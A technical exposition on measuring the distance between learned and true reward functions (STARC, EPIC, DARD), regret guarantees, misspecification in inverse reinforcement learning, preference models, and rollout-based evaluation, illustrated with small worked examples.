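The guarantee concerns all-pairs regret, the most true return an agent could lose by moving from any policy to one that the learned reward rates at least as highly. Write range(J) for max_π J(π) − min_π J(π). A distance d is sound if there is a positive constant U such that, for all rewards R and R̂ and all policies with Ĵ(π₂) ≥ Ĵ(π₁),

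J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≤ U × range(J) × d(R, R̂)

It is complete if there is a positive constant L such that, for all R and R̂, at least one pair of policies with Ĵ(π₂) ≥ Ĵ(π₁) satisfies

J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≥ L × range(J) × d(R, R̂)

Completeness also requires the distance between two rewards to be 0 if each gives every policy the same return, since the inequality doesn't cover that case.

It is easy to define a distance that is only sound or only complete. Setting the distance between any two different rewards to 1 is sound, because normalised regret never exceeds 1. Setting all distances to 0 is complete. A distance d with both properties is informative, because the normalised all-pairs regret always lies between L × d and U × d, where the constants L and U may depend on the environment but not on the rewards.

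### Building a STARC metric

STARC has the same three stages as EPIC: canonicalise, normalise and measure. The main difference is that EPIC's canonicalisation removes only potential shaping, whereas STARC's also removes S'-redistribution. STARC's canonicalisation must be linear, and it must give two rewards the same result exactly when they differ only by those two changes.

The most practical choice is value-adjusted levelling (VAL):

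c(R)(s, a, s') = E[ R(s, a, S') − V^π(s) + γV^π(S') ]

The expectation is over the next state S' that action a leads to from state s. π is any fixed policy, such as choosing actions at random, and V^π(s) is its expected return from s under R. The right side averages over next states, so redistribution does not change it. Shaping with a potential Φ adds γΦ(S') − Φ(s) to the reward and lowers the value of each state by its potential. The two value terms therefore change by Φ(s) − γΦ(S'), which cancels the change in the reward.

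An agent can take a gamble that pays 10 or 0 with equal probability, or a safe option that pays 7. The gamble is worth 5 on average, and an agent that chooses between the two options by coin toss earns 6 on average. Subtracting 6 gives canonical rewards of −1 for the gamble and 1 for the safe option. A learned reward that assigns 5 to the gamble, win or lose, and 7 to the safe option has the same canonical form.

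The normalisation stage removes positive scaling by dividing the canonical reward by its norm, unless the reward is zero everywhere. Any norm can be used. The last stage measures the distance between the two normalised rewards, using any norm or any metric that stays within constant factors of one. Skalse and Abate use the L2 norm in both stages and halve the final distance so that it runs from 0 to 1. Their canonicalisation picks the reward with the smallest L2 norm among all those that differ from the original only by shaping and redistribution.

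For the corridor, canonicalising only subtracts the average. The true reward (10, 6, 0) becomes (4.67, 0.67, −5.33) and the learned reward (10, 0, 6) becomes (4.67, −5.33, 0.67). Both have an L2 norm of 7.12. Dividing both by 7.12 leaves them 1.19 apart, so the halved distance is 0.60. This equals the EPIC distance with equal weight on all three rooms, because every action has a deterministic outcome and there is nothing to redistribute.

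### The angle between two rewards

In a finite MDP, the occupancy measures of all policies form a polytope, a solid with flat faces. In the corridor, this polytope is a triangle whose corners correspond to the policies that always enter A, B or C.

A reward is a vector in the same space. Return is an inner product, so it depends on how far the policy lies in the reward's direction. Only the component of the reward parallel to the polytope affects how policies compare, because policies don't differ in any other direction. In the corridor, subtracting the average removes the component perpendicular to the triangle's plane. Skalse and Abate show that this kind of projection is a valid canonicalisation in general.

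Once the arrows have the same length, they differ only in angle. In the corridor the angle is 73 degrees, and the halved L2 distance is the sine of half the angle. Skalse and colleagues observe that every STARC metric is within constant factors of this angle. Two rewards rank all policies the same way if their arrows point in the same direction, but if the arrows differ by even a small angle, some pair of policies has equal value under one reward and unequal value under the other.

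### What the theorems establish

Skalse and colleagues prove three things for finite MDPs in which every state is reachable. A STARC distance is 0 exactly when the two rewards order all policies alike, every STARC metric is both sound and complete, and any two pseudometrics with both properties are equivalent up to constant factors. (A pseudometric is a distance that may be 0 between different objects.)

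The proof of soundness starts like that of EPIC's bound. If the normalised canonical rewards differ by at most e on every transition, switching to a policy with at least as high a return under R̂ loses at most 2e/(1 − γ) under the normalised true reward. To get back to the original scale, the proof multiplies by the size of the canonical reward, then bounds that size by a multiple of the range of returns. This is possible because a canonical reward is zero exactly when the range is zero. This step would fail if the canonical reward still contained parts that affect no policy's return.

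The proof of completeness uses the fact that the polytope contains a small ball. Since the arrows differ by some angle, there is a line across the ball along which return under R̂ is constant but return under R is not. The two ends of that line are policies with equal return under R̂, and the difference in their true return grows with the angle.

Any two such distances are therefore equivalent. If d₁ is complete and d₂ is sound, then L₁d₁ is at most the normalised regret, which is at most U₂d₂, so d₁ ≤ (U₂/L₁)d₂. Swapping the roles of d₁ and d₂ gives the reverse bound.

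These results connect the policy-invariance criterion to regret. Rewards at distance 0 satisfy the strict version of the criterion. Rewards at a small positive distance do not, but the distance limits the resulting regret.

### What the constants leave open

The theorems guarantee that U and L exist but don't give their values. In the corridor, plane geometry shows that the normalised all-pairs regret is always between 1 and about 2.31 times the halved L2 distance, so a distance of 0.01 guarantees a regret of at most about 0.023. In other environments, the guarantee is much weaker.

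A dispatcher handles a routine call 999 times in 1,000 and an emergency once, with two options each time. The right choice is worth 0.01 more than the wrong one on a routine call and 1 more in an emergency. A learned reward has the emergency right but reverses the preference on routine calls. Its halved L2 distance from the true reward is only 0.01, because the emergency dominates both rewards. But routine calls are so common that acting on the learned reward loses 91% of the range of attainable returns. The all-pairs regret is 1, so U must be at least 100 here.

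A large distance can also occur with small regret. If the right choice is worth 1 more in both situations and the learned reward is wrong only about emergencies, the distance is 0.71, the same as for unrelated rewards, but the all-pairs regret is only 0.002. So even where small regret requires a "small" distance, that distance can be quite large.

Both problems arise because the L2 norm counts every transition equally, however rarely it happens. One member of the STARC family avoids them. Skalse and colleagues prove that the range of returns is a norm on canonical rewards, so we can use it both to normalise rewards and to measure the distance between them. Let D be the range of returns under the difference between the two normalised rewards. In every environment, the normalised all-pairs regret lies between D/2 and D.

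The upper limit follows from splitting the loss in two. After normalisation, the agent's loss under R when it moves from π₁ to π₂ equals its loss under R̂ plus its loss under R − R̂. The loss under R̂ is never positive, because π₂ has at least as high a return as π₁ under R̂, and the loss under R − R̂ is at most D by definition. The lower limit comes from two policies whose gap in return differs by D between R and R̂. Mixing in the best and worst policies gives a pair whose returns under R̂ are equal or wrongly ordered, and reduces the disagreement by at most half. For the dispatcher, D is 1.82 for the mistake about routine calls and 0.002 for the mistake about emergencies.

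Obtaining these explicit constants requires extra computation. To find D, an evaluator must solve six optimisation problems, one each for the best and worst policies under the true reward, the learned reward and their normalised difference. Direct reward comparison was meant to avoid this policy optimisation.

### Why EPIC's bound isn't enough

Skalse and colleagues extend EPIC's regret bound from optimal policies to all pairs of policies, but they also prove that EPIC is not sound in any environment. These results are compatible because their bound multiplies the distance by the L2 norm of the reward, while soundness requires a bound that multiplies it by the range of returns.

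Raising the stakes of the gamble shows how the two come apart. The odds are even, and the payoffs are as follows.

| | Win | Lose | Average for gambling | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1,005 | −995 | 5 | 7 |
| Learned reward | 1,007 | −993 | 7 | 5 |

The two rewards have opposite preferences, so an agent that acts on the learned reward has a normalised regret of 1. Their EPIC distance, with equal weight on the three outcomes, is only 0.001, because the gap between winning and losing dominates the correlation. Larger payoffs would bring the EPIC distance arbitrarily close to 0. EPIC's bound still holds, since the agent loses only 2 and the payoffs are about 1,000, but it doesn't show that 2 is the most the agent could have lost. The STARC distance is 1, because the two rewards are exact opposites after averaging over the outcomes.

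The small EPIC distance is still informative, because these two rewards lead to the same choice in most possible environments. They lead to different choices about whether to gamble only when the probability of winning is between 49.9% and 50.1%, and EPIC is computed without that probability.

Skalse and colleagues also criticise DARD, which uses the transition probabilities but removes only shaping. The last term in its formula depends on both the current and the next state, which no shaping term can do. The canonical reward may therefore order policies differently from the original, and canonicalising it again may change it further. No one has proven a regret bound for DARD, though one may exist, so a small DARD distance could still come with large regret.

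They also prove that DARD is not complete, with an example in which three states follow each other in a fixed cycle whatever the agent does. Two rewards that agree on every possible transition but differ on impossible ones have the same policy ordering, yet their DARD distance is positive. The example requires the coverage distribution to give impossible transitions some weight. Wulfe and colleagues recommended DARD partly to avoid such transitions, so this seems a weaker objection in practice than the missing regret bound.

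### One environment or all of them?

Gleave and colleagues accept that EPIC doesn't bound regret from below, and argue that no distance could do so in arbitrary environments. Suppose the next state is random whatever the agent does. All policies then earn the same return, so the regret is 0 however different the rewards are. (This needs rewards that ignore the action, since otherwise the agent could still pick better-paid actions. The conclusion survives, because one class of counterexamples is enough.)

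This argument doesn't apply to STARC because each STARC distance is defined for a fixed environment. When actions don't affect the next state, all rewards that ignore the action have a canonical form of zero, so the STARC distance between them is 0. The two papers therefore don't contradict each other, since a distance can bound regret from below if it is defined separately for each environment, but not if the same distance is used for all of them.

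Another objection applies even if EPIC is judged as a distance for all environments. Suppose pressing a button in state s1 leads to either s1 or s2. One reward function gives 1 if the agent stays in s1 and 0.5 if it moves to s2, the other gives 0.5 and 1, and both give 0 for all other transitions. Whatever the transition probabilities, pressing the button has a positive expected reward under both functions, so both rank policies by how often they press it in s1. The two functions therefore agree in every environment, but EPIC puts a positive distance between them. Skalse and colleagues show that the same is true of any distance built like EPIC that removes only shaping and scale.

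A distance computed for one fixed environment can mislead if the environment changes. With the original payoffs of 10 and 0, the STARC distance between the true reward and the learned reward, which is 5 for a win or a loss, is 0 at even odds. If the probability of winning rises to 90%, the distance becomes 1, the maximum. The EPIC distance, with equal weight on the three outcomes, is 0.62 in both cases. That is too large for the first environment and too small for the second, but it would at least have given a warning to an evaluator who didn't know that the odds might change.

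Skalse and colleagues don't consider the dependence on the environment a meaningful limitation. VAL needs only samples of transitions, not their exact probabilities, and an evaluator who cares about a different environment can sample from that one instead. This works if the environment where the robot will be used is known and available for testing. If it isn't, the evaluator must either guess a set of plausible environments and compute a distance for each, or accept EPIC's weaker guarantee.

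An evaluator who switches environments should use the new one for the whole calculation. An appendix to the STARC paper suggests that one may compute only the values V^π in a separate, more convenient environment. The distance then stays invariant to shaping but not to redistribution. For example, if we average the gamble's payoffs at even odds but compute the values at 90%, the true reward gives −3 for gambling and −1 for playing safe, while the learned reward gives −1 and 1. The distance is no longer 0, even though the two rewards rank all policies the same way at even odds.

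### Is all-pairs regret too strict?

In the corridor, an agent that optimises the reward (10, 0, 6) loses nothing, even though the STARC distance between that reward and the true one is 0.60. If regret means the loss of an agent that finds an optimal policy for the reward it optimises, then a small STARC distance is sufficient for low regret but not necessary.

How much this matters depends on how well the agent optimises. Replacing a visit to A with a visit to C lowers the return by 4 under the learned reward and by 10 under the true reward. An agent whose return under the learned reward is 1 below the optimum can therefore lose up to 2.5 in true return, by entering A 75% of the time and C otherwise. Its normalised regret is then 0.25, compared with 0 for a perfect optimiser and 0.84 for the worst pair. A measure that limited the shortfall under the learned reward would probably describe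 real training better than either extreme.

However, the definition of regret can be relaxed only so far. Suppose a distance bounded the normalised regret of optimal policies from both sides. The rewards (10, 0, 0) and (10, 9.999, 0) both make A the best room, so optimising either one causes no regret under the other, and their distance would have to be 0. The same is true of (0, 10, 0) and (9.999, 10, 0), which both make B the best. Between (10, 9.999, 0) and (9.999, 10, 0), the normalised regret is only 0.0001, so their distance would also have to be tiny, and it would approach 0 as the gap between the two rooms' rewards closed.

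By the triangle inequality, the distance between (10, 0, 0) and (0, 10, 0) is at most the sum of those steps, so it would have to be 0. But an agent that optimises the second reward when the first is true enters B instead of A and has a normalised regret of 1. So even with three rooms, no pseudometric can bound the regret of optimal policies from both sides. An evaluator must either use a stricter notion of regret or, if only optimal policies matter, give up the lower bound or the triangle inequality.

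### Tests in random MDPs

Skalse and colleagues compared 223 ways of measuring the difference between rewards. They generated 192 random MDPs with 32 states, 4 actions and a discount factor of 0.95. For each MDP, they drew 16 pairs of random rewards and moved from one reward to the other in 16 steps, so that the test included similar rewards as well as unrelated ones. This gave 49,152 comparisons.

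The table shows how closely the distances correlated with the normalised regret of optimal policies. The first column of numbers uses the L2 norm both to normalise and to measure distance, as EPIC and DARD do. The second shows each canonicalisation's best result across all the norms tested.

| Canonicalisation | L2 norm | Best norms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.618 | 0.633 |
| EPIC | 0.778 | 0.830 |
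| DARD | 0.782 | 0.861 |
| VAL without averaging over next states | 0.782 | 0.876 |
| VAL (STARC) | 0.856 | 0.873 |

STARC is clearly ahead with the L2 norm. With better norms, most of its lead over DARD disappears, and a version of VAL that removes only shaping does slightly better than VAL itself. Every method except STARC did best with a norm that weights transitions by their probability. Skalse and colleagues suggest that such weighting may have much the same effect as removing redistribution, because it ignores impossible transitions and gives less weight to unlikely ones.

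This also makes the comparison with EPIC (0.856 against 0.778) less decisive than it looks. In these MDPs, an action typically has about five likely next states out of 32. The EPIC calculation weighted all 32 equally, so most of the transitions it compared almost never happen, which goes against Gleave and colleagues' advice. Weighting next states by probability in both steps raises EPIC's correlation to 0.823. The random rewards also varied independently from one next state to another, so redistribution matters more here than it would in a task where the reward depends mainly on the current state and action.

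STARC's results show how much the unspecified constants can matter. All versions that use VAL with normalisation are equivalent under the theorems, but their correlations range from 0.707 to 0.873. Without normalisation, no version of VAL exceeds 0.171. The test also measured the regret of optimal policies, which the lower bound doesn't cover, so the correlations support STARC as a practical predictor but don't test the completeness theorem.

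### An estimate of 0.9 for a distance of 0

The theorems assume finitely many states and actions, but an evaluator can still estimate a STARC distance for a robot by sampling. Skalse and colleagues tried this in Reacher, where the state has 11 continuous dimensions and the action has two. They trained a neural network to predict the values of a random policy, used it to canonicalise four hand-written rewards, and compared each with the true reward. They used the L2 distance without halving it, so distances range from 0 to 2, and unrelated rewards should be about 1.41 apart.

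| Reward compared with the true one | Estimated distance |
|---|---|
| True reward with random shaping | 0.90 |
| True reward plus a second, less important target | 1.26 |
| Random reward | 1.38 |
| Negative of the true reward | 1.71 |

The distances are in the expected order, but their values are off. The shaped reward is equivalent to the true one, so its distance should be 0, and the distance to the negative should be 2. Skalse and colleagues attribute the error to noise, which adds to a sum of absolute differences instead of cancelling out. They consider the error acceptable for ranking rewards, but it is a serious problem for the regret guarantee, because an evaluator who obtained 0.90 for a learned reward couldn't tell whether it was equivalent to the true one or badly wrong.

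The value function is a likely source of the noise. VAL adds the difference between two values to each reward. With the discount factor of 0.99 used here, a value can be up to 100 times as large as a single reward, so a 1% error in the values can be as large as the reward. EPIC needs no value function, so it avoids this source of error.

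## What if the assumed model of the human is wrong?

Suppose a person values the three rooms at (10, 6, 0) but enters B every day out of habit. A learner that assumes an optimal demonstrator concludes that B is worth at least as much as A and C. The true reward isn't in its feasible set, and more recordings of the same habit won't put it there. Always entering B has a worst-case regret of 0 over the set, but its true regret is 4. The minimax guarantee covers only the rewards in the set, so it doesn't bound the true regret.

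A softmax model allows for occasional mistakes, but if the person enters B nearly every time, a learner using that model will still infer that B is worth more than A. The learner can also be wrong about the person's options. If room A were locked and the learner didn't know, an optimal person would enter B, and the learner would draw the same false conclusion.

One possible remedy is to infer the demonstrator's rule from the data together with the reward.

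### Goals and mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that a learner can't infer both a human's reward and their planner from behavior without further assumptions. A planner is the rule that turns a reward into a policy, so a planner p and a reward R explain an observed policy π if p(R) = π. Even if the learner knows π completely, every reward explains it when paired with a planner that ignores the reward and always outputs π. Demonstrations from more environments don't help, since a planner can ignore the reward in all of them.

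The possible regret is large. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, by which any policy the learner chooses has, under some reward, at least half of the largest regret possible. If the negative of every reward is also possible, the proof is short. Take the reward with the widest range of returns and write

[max J − J(π)] + [J(π) − min J] = max J − min J

The first bracket is the regret of π under this reward, and the second is its regret under the negative of this reward. They add up to the whole range, so at least one is half the range or more.

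A preference for simple explanations does not solve the problem, because some absurd explanations are also very simple. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three of them, measuring simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of an object. The last column shows what a robot would do if it maximised the reward in each.

| Planner | Reward | Robot's behaviour |
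|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and outputs the observed policy | 0 everywhere | Anything, since all policies tie |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for what the person does, 0 otherwise | Copies the person |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for what the person does, 0 otherwise | Avoids what the person does |

Running an explanation's planner on its reward produces the policy, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. Each of these three explanations adds only a few lines to that program, so all of them are close to the minimum length.

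The same method produces another explanation by reversing the sign of the correct reward and adding a step to the planner that reverses it back. A competent person who values the rooms at (10, 6, 0) enters A, and so does a person who values them at (−10, −6, 0) and always makes the worst choice. This explanation is almost as simple as the correct one, but a robot that maximises the reversed reward enters C and has a regret of 10.

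All of this assumes a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which the correct explanation is the shortest string. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the correct explanation is much more complex than the three absurd ones. They point out that it would have to specify each bias in detail, including why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They add that judgements of what is rational vary between cultures and even within one person. This evidence is suggestive at best, but the mirror-image argument doesn't depend on it, because even if the correct explanation were the simplest, its mirror image would be almost as simple.

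### Can anything break the tie?

One reply is to count an explanation's running time as well as its length. The planner in the second row is wasteful because it recomputes what the person would do for every action it considers. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that the first explanation needs no extra time, and that the other two can avoid the waste if planners may read the reward's code. Another suggestion is to require the planner and the reward to be about equally complex. This excludes all three explanations as they stand, but using the first in some states and the second in others can divide the complexity between planner and reward in any proportion.

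A more promising reply is to look at how the person decides. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who has a full house and calls. Only four tens would beat her, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice may want money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and have taken his confidence as a sign that he has the four tens. In this hand the two rewards are negatives of each other, and both versions of Alice act sensibly given what they believe. The steps of her reasoning would show which reward she has. But to find those steps in a human brain, someone would first have to establish which activity represents the cards and which represents Bob's manner.

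The remaining option is to assume something about the planner. People constantly judge each other's goals and mistakes, and often agree, so they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few such assumptions, together with enough data, would be enough to solve the problem. Shah and colleagues made an early attempt to learn the planner from data in 2019, but Skalse and Abate report that it met significant practical difficulties.

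An IRL algorithm that assumes Boltzmann rationality rules out the possibility that the human has the opposite reward and acts to minimize it. But humans certainly don't fit the Boltzmann model exactly, so we need to know how wrong the model can be before the algorithm learns the wrong reward.

### Which errors are harmless?

If a learner assumes that a rule f produced the behaviour when the real rule is g, then with unlimited data it returns some reward R̂ for which f(R̂) = g(R), where R is the true reward. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) calls f robust to g if every such R̂ is equivalent to R. It considers both policy-invariance criteria for equivalence, having the same optimal policies and having the same policy ordering. The definition also requires that the learner would recover an equivalent reward if f were correct, and that g never produces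 a policy that is impossible under f. The theorems cover finite MDPs in which every state is reachable.

| Assumed model | Harmless for the optimal policies | Harmless for the policy ordering |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | No error | No error |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any rule that gives every action a positive probability and the optimal actions the highest | A wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | A wrong α, and some errors with no simple description | A wrong α |

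The optimality model has no tolerance for error because the learner assumes that the person's actions are exactly the best ones. If they are not, the learned reward has different optimal policies from the true reward. Even when the person does act optimally, the learner cannot reliably recover how the true reward orders policies, as the corridor example showed.

The Boltzmann model tolerates much more misspecification under the weaker, optimal-policy criterion. Suppose a person with the true reward (10, 6, 0) enters A 50% of the time, B 10% and C 40%, perhaps because the door to B is hard to find. A learner that assumes β = 0.1 infers rewards of about (16.1, 0, 13.9). It still ranks A first, so its regret is 0. But if A closes, it enters C and its regret is 6. The error counts as harmless only because the criterion is limited to the original corridor.

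Under the stricter criterion, the only harmless error is one in β, or in α for the maximum causal entropy model, because it just rescales the learned reward.

Confusing these two models can lead to a worse policy. Suppose one hall leads to two rooms worth 10 each, and another leads to a room worth 10.3 and a room worth nothing. With α = 1 and negligible discounting, a maximum causal entropy agent enters the first hall 60% of the time, because it values having two good options. A learner that assumes this agent is Boltzmann-rational infers that the first hall is better. A robot that acts on the inferred reward then enters the first hall and gets 10 instead of 10.3.

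### Small errors in the odds or the discount factor

The learner must also assume transition probabilities and a discount factor. Skalse and Abate prove that no model invariant to S'-redistribution is robust to wrong transition probabilities, and that no model invariant to potential shaping is robust to a wrong discount factor, provided that actions affect the next state in at least one state. All three standard models have both invariances. Skalse and Abate find the discounting result surprising because researchers often choose the discount factor rather arbitrarily.

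These first theorems use a yes-or-no criterion, so they leave open whether a small error could cause only a small difference between the rewards. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, answer this with the halved L2 version of the STARC distance. They show that any error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities, however small, rules out a guarantee that the distance is below 0.5. They describe rewards at this distance as nearly orthogonal, although the angle between them is 60 degrees.

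Take the gamble at even odds again, with true payoffs of 10 and 0 against a safe 7, and suppose the learner believes that it wins 51% of the time. From a Boltzmann-rational person's choices, it correctly infers that the gamble is worth 2 less than the safe option. It may then return a reward of −142 for winning, 158 for losing and 7 for playing safe, because

0.51 × (−142) + 0.49 × 158 = 5

At the true odds, however, these payoffs average 8, so the gamble is the better choice under the learned reward. The STARC distance between the learned and true rewards is 1, the maximum. A robot that plans with the learned reward and the correct odds will gamble, and its normalised regret will be 1.

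A robot that plans with the mistaken 51% plays safe and loses nothing, because the error in the odds cancels the error in the learned reward. For a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, this always happens in the original environment. The learned reward and the mistaken odds together make the person's most frequent actions optimal, and those actions are also optimal under the true reward and odds. Correcting the odds after learning the reward can therefore do more harm than leaving them wrong. The theorems compare the two rewards under the same odds and discount factor, so they matter most to someone who wants to know the reward itself or use it in a different planner.

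The theorems also allow every possible reward, and limiting the rewards would protect the robot here, as it did when the odds changed. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the rewards may remove such counterexamples, but the restriction must not exclude the true reward. In an extreme case from the earlier paper, only one transition has a nonzero reward, so a wrong discount factor doesn't change which policies are optimal.

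### Nearly the right policy

A model may also be wrong in an unspecified way, with the person's policy always staying close to what the model predicts. Skalse and Abate prove that a model tolerates all such deviations of size δ, with an error of at most ε in the reward, exactly when rewards more than ε apart always produce policies more than δ apart. They also prove that no continuous model, including both softmax models, has this property for any ε below 1 and any positive δ. This theorem uses the STARC distance for rewards and a distance similar to L2 for policies, and it assumes that the possible rewards include all those with some fixed L2 norm.

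This happens when the person hardly cares which room they enter. With β = 0.1, an agent with rewards (0.01, 0.006, 0) and one with (−0.01, −0.006, 0) both enter each room about a third of the time. Their probabilities differ by less than 0.0004, but the two rewards are exact opposites, at distance 1. Fixing the size of the reward doesn't exclude them, because we can add 10 to every room without changing any behaviour. The deviation can also arise when the model is correct, because a finite sample gives the learner only an approximate policy. It would take several million recordings to tell these two agents apart reliably.

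For regret, this is less alarming than it sounds, because the actual loss from confusing these two rewards is only 0.01, even though the normalised regret is 1. The proof would also fail if the learner could exclude both rewards that barely distinguish between policies and rewards so large that the demonstrator almost never makes a mistake.

For the Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models, Skalse and Abate also describe every deviation from the model that keeps the STARC distance between the learned and true rewards within ε. The person must behave exactly as the model predicts for some reward within ε of the true one. Someone who fits the model but acts as if B were worth 6.5 instead of 6 meets this condition if that change keeps the reward within ε of the true one.

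Skalse and Abate conclude that IRL is highly sensitive to misspecification and that people should use it cautiously to infer preferences. This conclusion is justified for anyone who needs a guarantee, but the theorems establish only that bad cases exist, not how often they occur. Skalse and Abate cite an experimental study by Chan and colleagues (2021), who tried many models from behavioural psychology. They found that wrong models could cause large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the models became more accurate.

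### Regret as a model of what people prefer

Regret also has a role in modelling the human. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of short trajectory segments, and the learner infers a reward from their choices. Most algorithms assume that people prefer segments with more reward in them:

P(σ₁ preferred to σ₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(sum(σ₂) − sum(σ₁)))

where sum(σ) is the total reward within segment σ. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge how good the decisions were. They replace the summed reward with the negative of the segment's regret, which is the sum of its immediate regrets, V⋆(s) − Q⋆(s, a), without discounting.

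Knox and colleagues compare a segment in which a car speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't yet hit it with one in which a car escapes a crash with a scrape. The first segment contains more reward because the scrape is penalized, but the second has less regret, and most people would probably prefer it.

Knox and colleagues prove that the regret model is identifiable under the weaker policy-invariance criterion. Suppose the model itself generated the answers, and the learner has infinitely many comparisons of every possible pair of segments of some fixed length. Then every reward that fits these answers best has the same optimal policies as the true reward, for any MDP and any segment length. The learner also infers the discount factor, and the guarantee holds only when the learned reward is used with the learned discount factor.

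The proof ranks segments by how often they win. A segment has zero regret if every action in it is optimal and positive regret otherwise, so the segments at the top of the ranking contain exactly the optimal actions. The answers can be noisy, as long as the segment with less regret wins more than half the time and segments with equal regret win equally often.

The summed-reward model can fail this test. Suppose a safe action gives 0, while a risky one gives either 11 or −10 with equal probability. The risky action is better because it averages 0.5. Without noise, people who follow the summed-reward model prefer winning to playing safe and playing safe to losing. Their preferences would be the same if winning gave only 9, although the safe action would then be better. People who follow the regret model would prefer the risky action when winning gives 11, even if they lose, and the safe action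 when winning gives 9.

Noise in the answers solves this problem, but it doesn't help identify a constant added to the reward for every step. In a maze, for example, an agent might get a reward of −1 per step until it reaches the exit. If both segments in each comparison have the same number of steps, adding 2 to every step's reward raises their totals equally, so no answer changes. But the agent now gets 1 per step, so it will avoid the exit forever. Knox and colleagues report that this problem arose dramatically in their experiments.

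### The delivery experiment

To find out which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues taught subjects on Amazon Mechanical Turk a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the destination earned 50, hitting a sheep carried a penalty of 50, and each move carried a small penalty that depended on the road. After excluding subjects who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

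They scored each model by its cross-entropy loss on answers it hadn't seen, where lower is better. Guessing scored 0.69, the summed-reward model 0.62 and the regret model 0.57. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 50%, 54% and 57% for the subjects' actual answers. The regret model is better, but both leave most of the variation unexplained. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, preferences also depended on how much each segment improved the vehicle's position, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3.

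Knox and colleagues then learned rewards from subsets of the answers and scored the resulting policies with the true reward. With about 180 or more preferences, both models always led to nearly optimal policies. With smaller samples, the regret model did so more often. The researchers had collected part of the data to help the summed-reward model, which did worse than acting at random without that part.

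The experiment has limits as evidence about human judgement. The subjects knew the reward because the instructions explained it in dollars. Every action had a deterministic outcome, so the experiment didn't test whether people prefer a good decision that turned out badly to a lucky mistake. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, depending on training and how the question is asked. The regret model also assumes that people recognise optimal behaviour. The game was designed to make this hard, but it would be harder still in an unfamiliar field. The model also needs optimal values for each reward the learner considers, and the experiments only approximated these values.

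If people judge by regret but the learner assumes summed reward, the reward that best fits single-step segments is Q⋆(s, a) − V⋆(s), plus any constant. Apart from the constant, this is the true reward averaged over next states and shaped by the optimal values, so it ranks all policies correctly in the original environment, but not always in others. In the gamble at even odds, gambling has a regret of 2 whether it wins or loses, so these people are indifferent between the two outcomes. The learner therefore gives winning and losing the same reward, 2 less than playing safe. These are the earlier rewards of 5, 5 and 7 with 7 subtracted from each, so they fail in the same way when the odds improve.

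## How well is regret measured in experiments?

Evaluators usually measure regret on a benchmark with rollouts. They run the reward-learning algorithm, freeze the reward function it returns, and train a new policy on that reward. They then run the policy many times and average its return under the true reward. Because reward learning and policy training are both random, evaluators repeat both with different seeds. They compare the average with the best achievable return or, if they can't compute that, with the return of a policy trained on the true reward.

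In a small MDP, an exact planner can replace the training step, and the result is the regret itself. For a simulated robot, training rarely finds an optimal policy. Write π̂ for an optimal policy under the learned reward and π̃ for the policy that training actually produces. The measured loss has two parts:

max_π J(π) − J(π̃) = [max_π J(π) − J(π̂)] + [J(π̂) − J(π̃)]

The first bracket is the regret of the learned reward and the second is the effect of imperfect training, but the experiment measures only their sum. The second bracket can also be negative. Suppose room A is closed and the learned reward is (10, 0, 6). A perfect optimiser enters C and loses 6. If training stops while the optimiser still chooses between B and C by coin toss, it loses only 3 on average. With the correct reward (10, 6, 0), the same unfinished optimiser also loses 3 on average. The two rewards therefore get the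 same score, although their regrets are 6 and 0.

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists choices that could affect such a score, including the training algorithm, the policy's network architecture and the amount of computation, and notes that it is unclear which matter most. Trying them all is rarely practical, because each combination needs its own training runs. Training a policy on the true reward with the same settings is a useful control. If that policy also does badly, the problem is probably the optimiser. If it does well, the learned reward may be wrong, or it may be right but harder to optimise.

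A faulty reward can also pass a rollout test if the test environment never exposes the fault. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes a reward model trained on an expert's transitions in a gridworld called CoinFlipGoal. The model's outputs closely matched the true reward there, but an analysis of which parts of the image influenced those outputs suggested that it had learned a different rule. In a new environment with an object that destroys the goal, the learned reward would lead an agent to that object, and the agent would get a true return of 0.

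### Scoring the old policy or training a new one

Many experiments don't train a new policy on the learned reward. Adversarial IRL and most methods that learn from preference comparisons train a policy while they learn the reward, so evaluators can score that policy instead. But its return doesn't show whether the final reward could train another policy, because the reward kept changing during training and at each stage only had to be roughly right about behaviour close to the policy's own. In PointMaze, both adversarial IRL methods produced good policies this way, but new policies trained on the same rewards did badly.

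McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, studied this failure in preference learning. They call the policy trained alongside the reward the sampler, because it generates the behaviour to be compared, and they call a new policy trained on the frozen reward the relearner. In one experiment with HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, a simulated judge compared 2,000 pairs of 50-step segments, giving noisy answers that depended on the true reward. The researchers varied how long the sampler trained, up to eight million steps, but kept the number of comparisons fixed. For each training length, they learned ten rewards and trained five relearners on each.

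With longer training, the samplers' returns rose and the relearners' returns fell. Judging the rewards by the samplers' returns alone would have favored the ones that were worst for training a new policy.

McKinney and colleagues suggest that this happened because a well-trained sampler produces mostly good behaviour, so the training data contains few examples of anything else. The reward model therefore learns little about the random movements that a new policy starts with. This explanation is plausible, but they present it as a hypothesis.

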